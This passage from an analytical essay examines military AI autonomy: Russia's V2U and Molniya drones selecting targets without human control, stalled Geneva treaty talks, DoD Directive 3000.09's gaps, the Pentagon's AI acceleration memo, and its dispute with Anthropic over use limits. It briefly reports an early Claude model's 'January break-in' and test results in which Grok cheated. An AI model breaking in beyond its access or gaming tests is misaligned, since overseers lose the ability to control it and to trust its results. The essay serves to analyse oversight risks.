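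There is also good evidence that armies choose human control when it works. A drone that trails a fiber-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fiber-optic drones rose from about 20% to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. But the cable adds weight and limits how far a drone can fly, so it can't replace automatic guidance everywhere.

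Ukraine's government says that a person still decides whether to strike, and in March 2026 KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described AI use there as mainly keeping a human in the loop. But there is visible pressure to go further. A Ukrainian brigade said that month that its "Bumblebee" drones, from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot.

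### A drone without a modem

Russia probably took the larger step toward autonomy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which searches for targets with a camera and an Nvidia computer. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, which gave operators at least some connection to them, but those it intercepted in October and November had no modems.

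Removing the modem left the drone with no control link to jam, but it also meant that nobody could stop an attack after launch. Engineers can gradually improve a drone's vision, but removing the operator's ability to call it back was a jump in autonomy. Outsiders learned of the change only because Ukrainian experts took apart the wreckage.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones on a planned mission came across a group of vehicles and civilians, left their route, circled and attacked. The attack showed why a way to call the drones back might matter. CSIS writes that Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite civilian casualties. The argument from small opportunities fails here because the people who could respond either didn't mind the casualties or thought the drone was worth them.

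The same change may now be reaching cheaper weapons. The Molniya is a foam and plywood drone whose first version reportedly cost about $300. Russia launched around 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more expensive Lancet. All mass-produced versions have basic AI guidance, but CSIS reported in 2026 that an operator first chose the target.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development," 2026), analysis of the debris showed that the drone had selected its own target. One wreck doesn't show how many Molniyas can do this. But if Russia gave this ability to 2,200 drones a month and one in 100 selected the wrong target, there would be 22 mistaken strikes a month.

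Each V2U carries at most 3 kilograms of explosive, so a single drone can do only limited damage, and even a fault across the whole fleet would be a local vulnerability in Carlsmith's sense. The Ukrainian record therefore shows that war can remove human control quickly, but not that this has yet created a danger anywhere near humanity losing control of AI.

### China and the talks in Geneva

There is much less evidence from China. It hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no battlefield record to compare with Ukraine's. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Elsa Kania had already described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Scharre and Horowitz make the same argument about speed, so each side can find a reason to hurry in the other's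 writing.

In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that rivals can agree to limit AI autonomy when exceeding the limit would harm both, even though neither can easily check that the other is complying.

A treaty on autonomous weapons looks distant. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters during a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the conference decides by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate." Governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled.

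The talks on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, when a group of experts is to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. Even if the talks succeed, *D* for an international rule will be several years, while the V2U lost its modem in about three months.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

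Most autonomous weapons are, in effect, released in stages, with a retest at each step. Senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and repeat them if the system changes, for example through machine learning.

The directive also makes exceptions for the pressures of war. Ships and bases can use supervised automatic defenses against sudden attacks without the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link, as it might under jamming, it could not pick a target that a person hadn't already selected. A V2U would break that rule on every flight, so an American commander facing heavy jamming would have a reason to ask for a fully autonomous weapon instead.

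The directive has a large gap for general-purpose agents. It doesn't apply to cyber operations, where such agents have done the most alarming things so far. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes an agent that plans a campaign or recommends targets, as long as a person gives the final order. Such an agent could still influence hundreds of strikes that people approve as quickly as programmers approve commands.

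### Agents on military networks

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January. Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't say whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement among the department's offices, but in either case he favored moving before everything is ready.

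Several of the memo's orders bear directly on the size of steps:

- **New models.** The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- **Access to data.** An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.
- **Waivers.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles.
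- **Money.** Future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps their missions.

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it too. The public memo doesn't mention the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. Defense One covered the memo under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

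General-purpose models had reached the military by then. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial AI models to about three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The January memo extends the site to all classification levels. A separate project, Agent Network, is to develop agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it.

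Giving a chatbot to three million people can add little to what the AI has access to. Agent Network could add much more access with far fewer users, so it matters much more for the argument from small opportunities. An agent with credentials for a command system could have access to every weapon that system directs. The V2U's simple vision software would be harmless without a drone to steer, but a capable agent could misuse a whole fleet of drones, even if each had very little intelligence. The memo called for first demonstrations within six months, though a demonstration doesn't prove that anyone has put such an agent in charge of real operations.

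The 30-day target would be a particular problem for *D*. Six months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic learned of the January break-in by an early version of the model. On the Pentagon's schedule, a model with a similar history could be on military networks for five months before anyone knew about it. Military use might shorten the delay if soldiers report strange behavior quickly, and Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years." But secrecy would keep many of those reports from the outside researchers who could explain them.

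The case for the strategy is that keeping an older model also has drawbacks, since a newer one may make fewer mistakes and an enemy won't wait for a thorough evaluation. This is a good reason to test quickly, but a weaker reason to give each new model all of its predecessor's access, because the department could update models monthly while expanding their access much more slowly.

### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

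The same memo led to a dispute over who may limit what a military agent does. Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." These details and most of the early dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes it.

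| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department orders Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days |
| August 27 | A federal judge in California strikes down one of two legal designations |
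| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The courts could reach different results because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The California judge, Rita Lin, called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She blocked the government from telling contractors to drop unrelated business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

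The Washington court found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own systems. Its ruling also limits contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. The ban it affirmed also covers Mythos, because the removal order applied to all Anthropic products. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

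The Pentagon has a reasonable point about authority. Elected governments normally decide how to fight, and a commander can't rely on software whose maker may object to the mission. Accepting "any lawful use" also wouldn't oblige the military to build an autonomous weapon on Claude. But a use can be lawful long before anyone has tested it well. Without the contract's prohibition, the remaining check on an autonomous weapon would be the department's own review, while its leaders are telling staff to remove obstacles.

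In this dispute, the Pentagon did the opposite of what Hanson expects from customers when it tried to punish a supplier for insisting on a limit. Other AI companies could see the consequences of refusing, and the Pentagon could turn to them instead, since Grok was already joining its networks in January.

The dispute also shows that a supplier's terms have little to do with an AI's disposition. Both prohibitions covered people's use of Claude and involved no test of how it would behave with broad access. When the Pentagon replaces Claude because of its license, what staff learned from watching Claude may not apply to the next model. On Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Claude Fable 5.2. Those were not military tasks, and the military might not use either version, but a gap that wide is reason to test the new model before giving it the old one's permissions.
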